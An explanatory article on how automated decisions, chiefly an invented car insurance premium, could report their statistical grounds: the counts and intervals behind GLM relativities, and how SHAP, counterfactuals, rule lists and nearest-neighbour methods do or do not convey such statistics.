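# Automated decisions that report the statistics behind them, with insurance pricing as the main example

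## What would it mean for a decision to come with its statistics?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer model makes wholly or mainly. Insurers use such models to set premiums, the prices of their policies, and lenders use them to accept or refuse loans. When a driver gets a high quote for car insurance, much of the explanation concerns other people. The insurer has records of earlier drivers, some of whom had accidents, and a model fitted to those records estimates a higher expected cost for some drivers than for others. A decision comes with its statistics if the person can see its statistical grounds, which are the past cases the estimate rests on, how many there were, what happened to them and how certain the estimate is.

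People who ask for an explanation often get little information. *From Explaining to Enabling* (Fernandes Machado and Huang, 2026) reports that motor premiums in Australia rose 8% in the 2024–2025 financial year, and that the country's financial regulator criticised insurers for not clearly explaining the causes to customers.

### From past cases to a figure

A model here is a calculation that takes recorded facts about a case, called features, and returns a number. In car insurance, the features might include the driver's age and postcode. The company fits the model to past cases, called the training data. Each row of this data might describe one earlier policy, with its features and its known result, such as the number of claims that year.

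*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes machine learning as replacing hand-written rules with a large set of examples and a procedure for finding patterns in them. The procedure typically starts with a formula that turns features into a result using adjustable numbers, or weights. It applies the formula to the examples, compares the outputs with the known results, and changes the weights to shrink the gap. Once further changes stop helping, the weights stay fixed. To price a new driver, the insurer's software applies the finished formula to that driver's features.

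By that point, most kinds of model no longer use the training data. Their weights summarize perhaps a million policies but don't record which policies shaped them. So an insurer can know every number in a good model and still be unable to say offhand which earlier drivers a quote is based on.

### Four answers to "why"

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) includes a fictional case that shows how widely the possible answers differ. Sarah is 35, has driven for 17 years and does a fifth of her driving at night. A sensor in her car records that she breaks the speed limit about once every two months. The insurer's system does not offer her the cheapest premium.

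The insurer could tell Sarah how much each feature affected her figure, such as how much night driving raised it and how much long experience lowered it. This is feature attribution, an explanation that divides a model's output among the features of the case. It would tell Sarah what affected the result, but not whether night drivers actually have more accidents.

Or it could tell her what change would alter the result, for example that she would have had the cheapest premium if she had driven less at night. This is a counterfactual explanation, which *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed for automated decisions. A company can produce one even for a very complicated model, since it only has to rerun the model with altered inputs. But the explanation gives the person little to examine. Writing about government decisions in *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk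 objects that the recipient doesn't fully understand the reasons and has no idea how reliable the procedure was, and so can only follow the advice or ignore it.

The insurer could also describe past cases and their outcomes. In one version of the study's scenario, it tells Sarah about Claire, an earlier customer aged 38 with similar habits, who had one accident in the following year. One customer's accident proves very little. A participant in the study said of explanations of this general kind, "I don't know how many previous customers they're basing it on". The insurer would give Sarah statistical grounds for its decision if it also told her how many drivers were like Claire, how many accidents they had, and how uncertain the resulting accident rate is.

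Finally, Sarah may want to know why the firm uses that figure at all. Selbst and Barocas distinguish describing a model's rules from explaining why the rules are what they are, and argue that explaining why requires looking into how people developed the model. Good statistics do not answer this question. In *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?* (2017), a Princeton CITP blog post, the computer scientist Ed Felten imagines a lender that considers the colour of applicants' socks because sound studies show that sock colour is associated with default, even after controlling for other factors. An applicant could find no fault in any of those studies and still think the practice unreasonable.

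Researchers often call a reply to that complaint a justification. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was made. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) similarly reserves "explanation" for the actual reasons, and warns that justifications and explanations very often differ in research on explainable AI. Statistics about past cases can justify a decision without necessarily explaining it. If drivers like Sarah had more accidents than others, that is a good reason to charge her more, but whether it also explains her figure depends on the model.

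### What a full report would contain

A full report of the statistical grounds would have seven parts, each of which gives the person something different to check.

| Part of the report | What a person can check or contest |
|---|---|
| The supporting subset (the group of past cases shown as the basis for the decision) and the rule for choosing it | Whether these people resemble her in the ways that matter, and whether another reasonable rule would give another rate |
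| The size of the subset | Whether the figure rests on a dozen drivers or on many thousands |
| The outcomes in the subset | Whether these drivers really did have more or dearer claims, and what the insurer counted as a claim |
| The same figures for everyone else | Whether the group differs from other drivers at all |
| The uncertainty of the figure | Whether chance alone could account for the difference |
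| The age and source of the data | Whether the records are out of date, come from another market or contain errors |
| The steps from the statistic to the decision | How much of the result comes from past cases and how much from the firm's own choices |

To interpret a group's claim rate, a person also needs to know the group's size and the rate among other drivers. Suppose that 8 of 100 similar drivers made a claim last year, compared with 6% of all other drivers. The standard error of a rate p in a group of n people is roughly √(p(1−p)/n), here about 2.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 3% to 13%. The 6% rate for other drivers is well inside that range, so these figures alone give little reason to charge the group more. If 800 of 10,000 similar drivers had made a claim, the rate would still be 8%, but the range would narrow to about 7.5% to 8.5%, and the difference from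 other drivers would be hard to explain by chance.

The mix of outcomes among similar cases can also show that a decision was close. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) fitted a model to records from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. They found 23 cases in which changing only the defendant's recorded race reversed the prediction, all very near the line between the two predictions. A prediction of "likely to reoffend" would not by itself show that such a case was close, but the researchers reasoned that an explanation based on similar cases would, because only a low percentage of those cases would support the prediction.

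Sarah's insurer gets from statistic to decision by sorting drivers into price tiers. Her estimated chance of an accident does not determine her premium until somebody decides where the cheapest tier ends, and no amount of data about Claire and others like her would reveal that cut-off. Setting a real premium involves further steps, including accounting for expenses and profit.

Official European guidance already recommends parts of such a report. According to good-practice recommendations quoted in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), organisations should describe how they build a profile of a person, "including any statistics used in the analysis". Legal requirements may differ.

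### Outcomes, predictions and decisions

"Drivers like you have a 9% risk of a claim" can mean that 9% of those drivers made a claim, or that the model's average output for them was 9%. The field's vocabulary makes the two easy to confuse. According to *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026), a machine learning model "predicts" whenever it returns an output for an input. Whether that output is correct depends on a truth independent of the model. Such a prediction may be about a policy that expired years ago.

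If an insurer supports its model's price with averages of the same model's predictions, the argument is circular. If the model overestimates a group's risk, those averages will also be too high and will seem to confirm the price. Only recorded outcomes can show that the model is wrong. This is a real risk in practice, as many methods presented as explanations compute summary statistics of a model's predictions, which Rudin (2018) observes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

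Recorded outcomes are noisy in small groups, where a few unlucky drivers can double the claim rate. A model that draws on the whole portfolio may well estimate such a group's risk better than the group's own record does. It seems sensible to report both the recorded rate and the model's estimate, labelled, so that a person can see where they differ. The model's estimates can also be uncertain, as Fernandes Machado and Huang show with an example from flood insurance. For one policyholder, moving the insured contents to upper floors lowered the predicted loss ratio, the model's measure of expected loss, from 0.46 to 0.31. But the 80% upper bound for the loss ratio after the move was 0.56, higher than the original prediction, so the predicted improvement might reflect only the model's uncertainty.

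Another kind of statistic is a count of past decisions. In another of the scenarios that Binns and colleagues wrote, a bank freezes an account on suspicion of money laundering, and its explanation includes the statistic that 1.5% of women have had their accounts frozen. This describes what the bank has done but doesn't show how many of those women had laundered money, which someone would need to know to judge whether the freezes had a basis.

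### True to the data or true to the model

Even a report built on real outcomes can mislead readers about how the model works. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show this with feature attribution in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They fitted a model to health survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index (BMI). They then used two methods to divide the model's output among the features, including BMI. One method breaks the correlations between features, and it correctly gave BMI no credit. The other keeps those correlations and gave BMI a share even though the model didn't use it, because BMI is correlated with waist size and the other features in the data.

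Chen and colleagues think either method can be right, depending on what the user wants to know. A refused loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs an account that is true to the model. When they tested this on a large set of peer-to-peer loans, changing the features that the true-to-the-model method ranked highest cut the predicted risk of default far more than changing those the other method ranked highest. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response wants to learn about the world rather than the model, and does better with an account that is true to the data.

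A statistical ground can also be true of the data without being part of the model's calculation. "Drivers in your postcode made more claims than average" may be true even if the model never uses postcode. Rudin notes that criminal history and age correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could match the outputs of a model that doesn't use race. A defendant who challenged the model on that basis would be challenging a calculation it never made. Conversely, an insurer can describe its formula exactly even though the part that raised the price is based on only a handful of old policies.

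*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) describes case-based explanations, which partly connect the model's reasoning to the recorded outcomes. They use the trained model to measure similarity and pick out the training cases nearest to the new one. The supporting subset then reflects how the model groups people, while the outcomes come from the records. This does not show that those cases produced the figure. Dodge and colleagues rate case-based explanation as the least faithful to the underlying system of the four styles they tested, though they note that people find it easy to understand and that it works well as a justification. That combination is a reason for caution when someone is contesting a price, and an honest report would make clear whether it explains how the model set the price or describes what happened to similar people.

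### The Information Commissioner's six types

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has its own classification of explanations for organisations that use AI in decisions about people. Its *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes rationale (the reasons for the decision), responsibility (who runs the system and who can review the result), data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact (the effects on the person and on society). Responsibility and impact have little to do with a decision's statistical grounds, but the other four are closely related to them.

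The rationale explanation includes how a statistical result applies to the individual, which is part of the path from statistic to decision. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), a consultation draft by ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science, goes further by making it a central task to explain how statistical inferences "played a part in your thinking". The data explanation covers the inputs to a particular decision and the sources of the training data. The safety and performance explanation covers error rates and a clear representation of uncertainty, such as confidence intervals, although ICO concedes that an organisation may be unable to guarantee accuracy for an individual.

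The fairness type looks closest, because it includes how the system treated similar people. According to the ICO, this means whether those people received the same decision. Sarah could therefore learn that similar drivers also missed the cheapest premium, but not whether they had accidents. None of the six types specifically includes the number of similar past cases behind one person's result, or what later happened in those cases.

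## What statistics stand behind one car insurance premium?

An insurer prices a car insurance policy by estimating what a year of cover will cost in claims, then adding money for expenses and profit. The estimate comes from past policies, but much of the rest of the price does not. The example from here on is a 22-year-old driver who lives in a city and recently made one claim. He pays a premium of 675 a year, in no particular currency. The driver, his insurer and all the figures about them are invented.

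### Claims, years and costs

Insurers measure past experience in insured time, or exposure, usually counted in policy-years. A policy that ran for six months adds half a policy-year. Claim frequency is the number of claims divided by the number of policy-years, and dividing by the number of policies instead can distort it. Most of the studies below use the same public records from French third-party motor insurance, which pays for the harm a driver does to others. After cleaning, *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) counts 676,782 policies and 35,976 claims, or about 5.3 claims per 100 policies. The rate per policy-year is higher, because no policy in these records counts for more than a year and some count for less. *Gini Score under Ties and Case Weights* (2025) reports an average of 7.36 claims per 100 policy-years in its version of the data.

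Claim severity is the average cost of a claim. Frequency times severity is the pure premium, the expected claim cost of one policy-year:

pure premium = (claims ÷ policy-years) × (total cost ÷ claims)

Insurers usually model claim frequency and claim cost separately, as Deprez, Verbeke and Verdonck (2026) explain in *Is TabPFN the Silver Bullet for Insurance Pricing?*. Every policy provides evidence about frequency, but only policies with a claim provide evidence about cost, which leaves 24,944 of about 678,000 policies in their French data. Costs are also erratic. When they tested cost models on five portions of these data, the standard deviation of the error was about as large as its average, mostly because of one outlier.

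The amount an insurer adds to the pure premium for expenses and profit is the loading.

### How the model gets a frequency

The standard pricing model is the generalised linear model (GLM). For the invented driver it has this form:

log(expected claims per policy-year) = b₀ + b(under 25) + b(city) + b(recent claim)

The number b₀ describes the base class, which here means drivers aged 25 or over who live outside cities and have no recent claim. Each of the other coefficients enters the sum only if the feature applies. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product, so each coefficient becomes a multiplier, called a relativity. The coefficient for drivers under 25 is 0.588, for example, and e to the power 0.588 is 1.8. The base class makes 0.05 claims a year, so the driver's expected frequency is

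0.05 × 1.8 × 1.25 × 1.4 = 0.1575 claims a year.

For a policy that runs for half a year, the model halves the expected number of claims.

The insurer's software estimates the coefficients by finding the values that make the recorded claim counts most probable, usually on the assumption that counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for rare events. *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026) notes that this is the same as minimising an error measure called Poisson deviance. At the best values, the model's expected claims and the recorded claims have the same total for every group that has its own coefficient. If under-25s made 562 claims, the model's expected claims for them also total 562.

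The software estimates all the coefficients at once, which matters when features are correlated. Suppose that 80% of this insurer's under-25s live in cities, against 40% of its older drivers. The younger group makes 1.96 times as many claims per year as the older one, but part of that difference comes from city traffic. The GLM includes that part in the city coefficient and gives a multiplier of 1.8 for being under 25.

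The whole portfolio contains 100,000 policy-years and 5,996 claims, and it supports the three relativities as follows.

| Feature | Relativity | 95% range | Policy-years with the feature | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.8 | 1.65 to 1.97 | 5,000 | 562 |
| City | 1.25 | 1.19 to 1.32 | 42,000 | 2,938 |
| One recent claim | 1.4 | 1.30 to 1.51 | 10,000 | 807 |

The insurer in this example uses its average cost of 3,000 a claim, though a real insurer would normally fit a second model for cost. The pure premium is therefore 0.1575 × 3,000 = 472.50. The loading is 30% of the final price, so the insurer divides 472.50 by 0.7 to get a final price of 675.

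### The drivers exactly like him

The insurer's records also contain drivers who match him on all three features. They account for 400 policy-years and 56 claims, a frequency of 0.14. If claims happen independently and at a steady rate, the 95% interval for the group's true frequency runs from about 0.11 to 0.18. He would pay 600 instead of 675 at the group's rate, and roughly 450 or 780 at the ends of the interval.

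The model predicted 63 claims from this group (400 × 0.1575), seven more than the group made. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten, so the gap is weak evidence against the model. It still needs explaining, because the insurer fitted the model to these same drivers.

The reason is that the GLM has no coefficient for this group. The 1.8 comes from comparing 5,000 policy-years of younger drivers with 95,000 of older ones, and the 1.25 from comparing city drivers of all ages with everyone else. The 400 policy-years are included in each comparison, but they make up only 8% of the under-25 data and 1% of the city data. If the insurer deleted them and refitted the model, the driver's premium would rise by only about 2.5%. The closest thing to a basis for his price is therefore the entire portfolio, rather than any subset of it, together with the assumption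 that the three effects multiply.

Assuming that the effects multiply makes the estimate more precise. The model's 95% range for his frequency is about 0.142 to 0.175, less than half as wide as the range from the matching drivers alone. But the narrow range holds only if the effects really do multiply. Being young, living in a city and having had a recent claim might together raise his frequency by less than the product implies, and then the model's figure would be too high despite its narrow range. The matching totals would not show this error, because if the model predicts seven claims too many from this group, it predicts seven too few from other under-25s, and the total for under-25s is still correct.

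Such errors occur in real data. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) fits GLMs to the French records, and one of them underestimates the claim frequency of the youngest drivers and overestimates it for drivers aged 28 to 42.

Actuaries look for such errors by comparing prices with recorded claims, though in much larger groups. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) shows why, using constructed data with a total exposure of 100,000. A plot of single policies is almost all noise. Sorting the policies by premium into ten bands of equal exposure shows clearly that policies with low premiums cost more than the model predicted and policies with high premiums cost less. The people paying high premiums were therefore subsidising those paying low ones. An insurer that runs this check could tell a driver how claims in his price band compared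 with the model's predictions. That would be useful, but the band would include people who reached the same price for quite different reasons.

### What the insurer could tell him

A simple GLM makes it possible to write nearly all of the full report that the previous section described. This driver's could read:

> Your premium is 675 a year. We expect your claims to cost 472.50, and the other 202.50 is for our expenses and profit, which we set at 30% of the price. We expect 0.1575 claims a year from you, or about 16 a year from 100 drivers like you, and we assume that each claim costs 3,000, our average for all drivers. To estimate your claims, we start from 0.05 a year, our figure for drivers aged 25 or over who live outside cities and have no recent claim. We multiply it by 1.8 for your age, 1.25 for living in a city and 1.4 for your recent claim. We worked out these numbers from all our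 policies together, which covered 100,000 policy-years and led to 5,996 claims. If it is right to multiply them for someone like you, the true figure is probably between 0.142 and 0.175. We also checked the drivers who match you on all three points. They made 56 claims over 400 policy-years, or 0.14 a year, compared with 0.06 for our other drivers. Because the matching group is small, its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.18. If we had based your price on that group alone, you would pay 600. Our records cover policies from 2022 to 2024. We will recalculate your premium if you tell us that we have your age, address or claims history wrong.

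With these figures, he could correct a mistake about his recent claim, which would lower the premium to about 482, or ask why 30% goes to the insurer. He could also argue for the 600. The insurer could fairly reply that a driver whose matching group had been unlucky would be glad not to be priced on 400 policy-years alone. An actuary might still give the group's own rate some weight, known as its credibility.

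Real tariffs are longer. A GLM for the French data in the comparison below has 50 estimated numbers, and a letter that explained each one would be too long for most readers. The insurer would have to choose which to print, perhaps those that changed the price most, and give the rest on request.

### What boosted trees and neural networks change

In this GLM, being under 25 multiplies expected claims by 1.8 in both the city and the countryside. If young drivers are especially accident-prone in cities, someone at the insurer has to suspect it and add a coefficient for the combination, called an interaction. Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich (2025) point out in *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* that modellers must build each interaction in a GLM by hand, whereas neural networks find interactions automatically, but people struggle to identify and interpret them.

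Boosted trees find interactions too. The software starts with one rate for everybody, then fits a small decision tree to correct it. The tree is a short series of yes/no questions that sorts policies into groups, and each group gets its own correction. Each later tree corrects some of the remaining error, often for hundreds of trees. A neural network learns combinations of the features by passing them through layers of weighted sums.

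Neither kind of model has a fixed multiplier like the 1.8. Youth might double one driver's estimate and raise another's by a third, depending on their other characteristics. The insurer could still tell the driver his expected frequency and the record of the 400 matching policy-years. It could no longer give the evidence for each factor, as the middle of the letter does, and would need feature attribution to replace that part. The range around the estimate is also harder to calculate. For a GLM it follows from the same equations as the coefficients, but other models need separate methods, such as the calibrated confidence intervals for expected claim frequency that *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) develops and applies to the French data.

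The insurer's potential gain in accuracy can be estimated from results that *Tab-TRM* (2026) collects for one fixed split of the French records. The paper also introduces a small neural network that refines its estimate in repeated steps. The error is Poisson deviance, in hundredths, on policies the models had not seen, and lower is better.

| Model | Estimated numbers | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One rate for everyone | 1 | 25.445 |
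| GLM | 50 | 24.102 |
| Generalised additive model (GAM), which replaces fixed factors with smooth curves | about 67 | 23.956 |
| Plain neural network | 792 | 23.819 |
| Tab-TRM, average of ten networks | 14,820 per network | 23.589 |

The best network reduces the error by only about 7% compared with using a single rate for everyone, and the GLM achieves about 72% of that reduction. The reduction is small because, as far as these records can show, whether someone has an accident in a given year is mostly chance.

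Other comparisons are less favourable to the complex models. Deprez and colleagues tested a GLM against XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, and TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial datasets. The GLM predicted claim frequency best on both French and Belgian data. For the cost of claims, the GLM had the worst gamma deviance (the matching error measure for costs) on the French data, and TabPFN's newest version was slightly ahead on the Belgian data. The frequency result probably overstates the GLM's advantage somewhat, because the researchers took XGBoost's settings from an earlier study instead of tuning them to these datasets. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, did tune their models, and found no overall winner for claim frequency on three public motor datasets. The GLM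 matched XGBoost on one, XGBoost was best on another, and an explainable boosting machine was best on the third. An explainable boosting machine uses small trees to build a separate curve for each feature, and for selected pairs of features, so an analyst can still plot every part of it.

Public datasets may be too small to show what a large insurer would gain from neural networks. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (Richman, 2026) used a motor portfolio with about 4.5 million training records. For the best family of neural networks, each doubling of the data removed about a quarter of the remaining gap between the error and its estimated minimum. An insurer with millions of policies may therefore have a better reason to give up its table of relativities than the French comparison suggests.

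Drivers have reason to care about a model's stability as well as its accuracy. When insurers refit their models on new data, a driver's price can change even if nothing about him has. Côté and Côté simulated such an update and measured how much predictions changed. The GLM's frequency predictions changed least on all three datasets. In the explainable boosting machine for the Belgian data, most of the interactions that contributed heavily to the instability were present only before the update or only after it. A letter based on that model could give "young and in a city" as a reason one year and leave it out the next. Starting the new model from the old one's predictions partly remedies the instability. This cut the average change in predictions by at least 30% for both the explainable boosting machine and XGBoost, usually while reducing accuracy by less than 1%.

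### Using trees to improve a GLM

Some actuaries use complex models to find patterns, which they then put into a GLM. Côté and Côté describe methods that use a black-box model to divide features such as age into bands, and then fit an ordinary GLM to the bands. *Bridging transparency and predictive power* (Luteijn, Tam and Fan, 2026) compares three hybrids. The most accurate starts with a model without interactions, fits boosted trees to what that model misses, and adds the strongest pairs of features from the trees to a new version of the model. For the invented driver, this might produce an extra factor of 0.9 for being both young and in a city. If the other factors stayed the same, his expected frequency would fall to about 0.142, and his letter would have one more line, with its own counts.

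The evidence comes from US life insurance data with 273,402 claims and may not carry over to car insurance. When Luteijn and colleagues tested the models on a random fifth of the data, adding the interactions closed about four fifths of the gap between a plain GLM and boosted trees. When they trained on 2012 to 2017 and tested on 2018 and 2019, which is closer to what an insurer does, adding the interactions closed only about a quarter of the gap. With a GAM, the same method closed about three fifths of the gap on the later years. Another hybrid, which uses trees to correct the coefficients of a GLM, did worse than the plain GLM on those years. Hybrids can keep the letter readable and recover some of the lost accuracy, but results from a random split overstate how much.

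### The parts of the price that are not estimates of risk

Richman notes that to turn a better frequency estimate into a better price, an insurer also needs a model of costs, corrections for bias, and allowances for margins, expenses, competition and how many customers stay. Several of these steps are not based on claims data.

The loading is the simplest part of the premium. This insurer sets it as a share of the price, so it grows with the driver's risk. A driver in the base class has a pure premium of 150 and pays about 214, of which 64 is loading. The invented driver pays 202.50 in loading. Some expenses, such as a broker's commission, rise with the premium, but a customer's being 22 is unlikely to triple the cost of administering a policy. Accident statistics could not justify the rest of the difference in loading.

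An insurer may buy a score from another company, based for instance on a person's credit history, and use it as another feature. If the driver's score carried a relativity of 1.1, his premium would be 742.50. The relativity would have statistical grounds, because the insurer could show him how many claims its customers with similar scores had made. But it might not be able to show him how the other company calculated his score, or whose records that company used.

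Insurers may also cap increases at renewal. Under the same tariff, this driver would have paid about 482 before his recent claim. If the insurer limits increases to 20%, he now pays about 579 instead of 675. The cap does not change his expected claims of 472.50, and the 96 difference has to come out of profit or other customers' premiums. A letter that listed only the relativities would not fully explain the price he was charged.

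Finally, the insurer may adjust the price to what a customer is likely to accept. Suppose that 130 of the 202.50 loading covers expenses, so that the insurer makes 72.50 if he renews at 675 and 117.50 if he renews at 720. If people like him renew 90% of the time at the lower price and 80% at the higher one, the expected profit rises from about 65 to 94, so the insurer charges 720. If a customer with the same claims risk would renew only 40% of the time at 720, the expected profit at that price is 47, so the insurer leaves the price at 675. The extra 45 is based on statistics about which other people renewed at which price, and a report limited to accidents and claims would leave these out.

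## Which explanation methods report statistics, and which do not?

The driver's letter could give the evidence for each factor because the insurer had kept the counts behind its relativities. Most tools for explaining a model do not use those counts. They analyze the finished model to explain why it returned a particular output for a particular person, so they work on almost any model, but their explanations do not include data about past drivers.

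### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a prediction among the features of a case, and called the method SHAP. It starts from a reference output, adds the person's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. Since the change can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. The value for feature i is

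φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! ÷ |F|! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here F is the full set of features, the sum runs over every set S of features other than i, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. The factorials give the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

With the base class as the reference, the driver starts at 0.05 claims a year. His age adds 0.04 if it is applied first but 0.07 if it is applied last, because it then multiplies a figure that his city and his recent claim have already raised to 0.0875. Averaged over the six possible orders, age adds 0.054, the recent claim 0.032 and the city 0.021.

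On the logarithmic scale the GLM's effects add, so the order of the features makes no difference and SHAP returns the coefficients ln 1.8, ln 1.25 and ln 1.4. Lundberg and Lee show that, in a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. If the insurer used its average driver as the reference, the city's share would shrink most, because 42% of the insurer's policy-years come from cities.

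| | Log scale, base class as reference | Log scale, average driver as reference | Share of the 675 premium, base class as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05 claims a year | 0.0585 claims a year | 214 |
| Under 25 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 233 |
| City | 0.22 | 0.13 | 91 |
| Recent claim | 0.34 | 0.30 | 136 |

(The last column adds up to 675 before rounding.)

A letter with the last column in it would be short, easy to read and correct about the model. But the driver would read that his age added 233 whether the insurer had estimated the 1.8 from 100 policies or from 100,000. With the portfolio described earlier, the 95% range for that relativity is 1.65 to 1.97. With a hundredth of the data, it would be roughly 0.7 to 4.4, and the insurer could not tell whether under-25s make more claims than other drivers.

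Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive way to divide a model's output among its features that has three properties: the parts add up to the output, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. All three properties concern the model's outputs, and none involves recorded claims. LIME, an older method that Lundberg and Lee bring under the same framework, doesn't use recorded claims either. It makes altered versions of the case, runs the model on them and fits a small linear model to the results. Using more cases only adds more made-up drivers with predicted claims.

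An insurer could add the missing information to its letter. For the GLM, the range of 1.65 to 1.97 becomes 0.50 to 0.68 on the log scale, and the insurer could print that next to the 0.59. This range comes from fitting the model, not from SHAP.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual for the driver might read: "You pay 675 because you made a claim recently. Without that claim, you would pay 482." In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell say that the change should ideally be as small as possible, but that the smallest change may not be the most useful, and they suggest offering several. Few would be useful to this driver, because he cannot undo the claim and will not be 25 for another three years. Moving out of the city would lower his price to 540.

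The three researchers want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time. The figure of 482 helps him contest the decision if the insurer has put somebody else's claim on his record, but not if he doubts that one recent claim justifies a 40% surcharge, since he learns only that the model applies one.

The paper acknowledges that a counterfactual describes what a belief depends on, whether or not the belief is true. A footnote gives the example of someone who thinks a person is more trustworthy for being a Capricorn. A lender that scored applicants by star sign could likewise give them accurate counterfactuals. The paper's conclusion acknowledges that checking a system for unfair treatment or racial bias would require statistics that counterfactuals cannot supply. An applicant who wants to assess the reason for a single price has much the same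 need for statistics.

### Trees and rule lists

Some models use a group's outcomes directly as the prediction for its members. In a single decision tree, everyone in the same final group, called a leaf, gets that leaf's claim rate. If the insurer's tree split drivers by age, city and recent claims, the driver's leaf would hold 400 policy-years and 56 claims, so his expected frequency would be 0.14 and his premium 600. The insurer could print those counts next to the price, and they would be its basis, whereas in the GLM's letter they were only a check.

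The disadvantage is that a tree estimates his rate from that leaf alone, so the estimate is much less certain than the GLM's. A tree that stopped after the question about age would put him in a leaf with 5,000 policy-years and 562 claims, which gives a range of about 0.10 to 0.12 for the rate, but most of the drivers in that leaf would have no recent claim. Trees are also known for changing completely after small changes in the data, so he could be in a different group next year even if he had done nothing.

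Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, developed the Bayesian rule list, a relative of the decision tree that reports its uncertainty. It is a series of "if" and "else if" rules, each with a risk and a 95% interval. They fitted one to the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, of whom 1,786 had a stroke within a year of diagnosis. One of their lists reads as follows:

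| Rule, applied in this order | Risk of stroke within a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% | 53.8% to 63.8% |
| Otherwise, cerebrovascular disorder (a sign of an earlier stroke) | 47.8% | 44.8% to 50.7% |
| Otherwise, an earlier "mini-stroke" | 23.8% | 19.5% to 28.4% |
| Otherwise, a blocked or narrowed carotid artery without infarction | 15.8% | 12.2% to 19.6% |
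| Otherwise, altered consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% | 12.2% to 20.2% |
| Otherwise, 70 or younger | 4.6% | 3.9% to 5.4% |
| Everyone else | 8.7% | 7.9% to 9.6% |

To build the list, the software first collects common conditions and pairs of conditions, over 2,000 in this case. It then tries out lists by adding, removing and moving rules, with a built-in preference for short lists and short rules. The risk beside each rule is (strokes + 1) ÷ (patients + 2), which is almost the plain stroke rate among the patients the rule covers. The interval comes from the same two counts. The list leaves the counts out, but a reader can roughly recover them. The width of the top row's interval, for example, implies about 370 patients.

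A patient has to read the list from the top to know which group she is being compared with. The 8.7% in the last row is the rate for people over 70 with none of the conditions in the rows above, and the rate for all people over 70 would be higher. The intervals also don't include uncertainty about the list itself, although many other lists fit the data nearly as well.

Letham and colleagues measured how much that last simplification reduces accuracy. They used AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had a stroke above a random patient who did not. The single list scored 0.756, while an average over all the sampled lists scored 0.775, about the same as a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) at 0.774. CHADS₂, the points score that doctors already used, scored 0.721. The averaged model's predictions are no longer each based on a single group of patients, and Letham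 and colleagues no longer call it interpretable.

The method predicts categories such as stroke or no stroke, so a car insurer would have to adapt it to claim counts and part-years of cover. The driver's line would then look much like the one from the tree, and would include the interval by default.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour system has no rules and hardly any formula. To price the driver, it finds the k past policies most like his and averages their claims. Hazard, Fusting and colleagues (2019), in *Natively Interpretable Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, write that "the model is the data". They worked for Diveplane, which sells this technology, but the description is accurate. The insurer could list every policy behind the price, and correcting or deleting one of those policies would change the price directly. The insurer could also report how far off its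 predictions for similar drivers had been.

The value of such a list as evidence depends on how the insurer measures similarity. The insurer has to decide, for example, whether a 24-year-old in the same city is more similar to the driver than a 22-year-old in a village. Hazard and colleagues name other familiar weaknesses: irrelevant features distort the distances, cases become hard to tell apart when there are many features, and k, the number of similar cases used, can be too small or too large. A small k is especially bad in insurance because claims are rare. Three claims in twenty policy-years would give a 95% range of about 0.03 to 0.44 claims per policy per year. A list long enough to support a price would contain hundreds of policies, and a count and a claim rate would be more useful to the driver than the list itself.

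Newer systems combine this idea with neural networks. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, started from TabICL, a pretrained network that, like TabPFN, takes a whole set of past cases as input whenever it makes a prediction. They replaced its last layer so that every prediction is a weighted average of recorded outcomes:

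prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Each y is the outcome of one past case, and the weights add up to 1. In one version, k cases get equal weight and the rest get none. The paper also reports the weights' perplexity, a measure of how concentrated they are, which is 400 if 400 cases count equally. On 55 datasets, its models predicted about as well as existing networks of this type.

With such a model, an insurer could show the driver a supporting subset that actually produced his figure. Explaining why those policies count as similar to his would be much harder, because the network measures distance in an internal space that it computes from the features and outcomes of the entire training set.

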